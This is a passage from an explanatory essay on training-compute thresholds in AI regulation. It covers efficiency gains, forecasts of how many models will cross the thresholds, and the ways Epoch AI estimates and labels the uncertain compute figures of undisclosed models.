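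Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that Hooker raises some relevant problems, but object that she pays too little attention to what a threshold is for and describes the existing rules inaccurately. In their view, a threshold should be a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, and doesn't have to measure how dangerous a model is.

When a compute threshold triggers a closer look, reviewers can clear harmless models above it, but a dangerous model below it may never be examined. Better training methods, distillation, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning all make such a miss more likely. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model as capable as one trained today at the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP in three years.

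Lowering the threshold would address this but cover more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Regulators may not have the staff to deal with so many, and the rules could burden a growing number of developers. Growing budgets are a reason to raise the threshold, while growing efficiency is a reason to lower it. The AI Act lets the Commission change the figure and add new benchmarks without full parliamentary approval, but changing one number cannot solve both problems.

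### What outsiders can know

Most leading developers of closed models publish neither the parameter count nor the training compute. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* calls on researchers to report compute routinely, partly because this would make it easier to tell how much progress comes from more compute and how much from better methods. Without reported figures, researchers have to estimate compute from news reports, known hardware purchases or the model's performance.

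Epoch labels the entries in its database by how certain they are. Each label stands for a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. For an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the ranges would be:

| Label | Margin in each direction | Range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | factor of 10 | 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | 6.5 × 10²³ to 6.2 × 10²⁶ |

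Even the narrowest range includes the European threshold, and the widest also includes the American one. Epoch uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate because information about its training time and hardware comes from secondhand reports. The margins apply to whichever of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size is least certain, so the compute figure can be more certain than its label suggests.

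When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models with known compute, finds the compute at which the curve reaches the unknown model's score, and combines the results from many tests. The method assumes that the unknown model is about as efficient as the others. It would overestimate the compute of a model with unusually good post-training, such as GPT-5, because it would attribute all of that model's ability to a larger training run. These estimates also can't be used as evidence that compute predicts test scores, and Epoch advises leaving them out of any such analysis.
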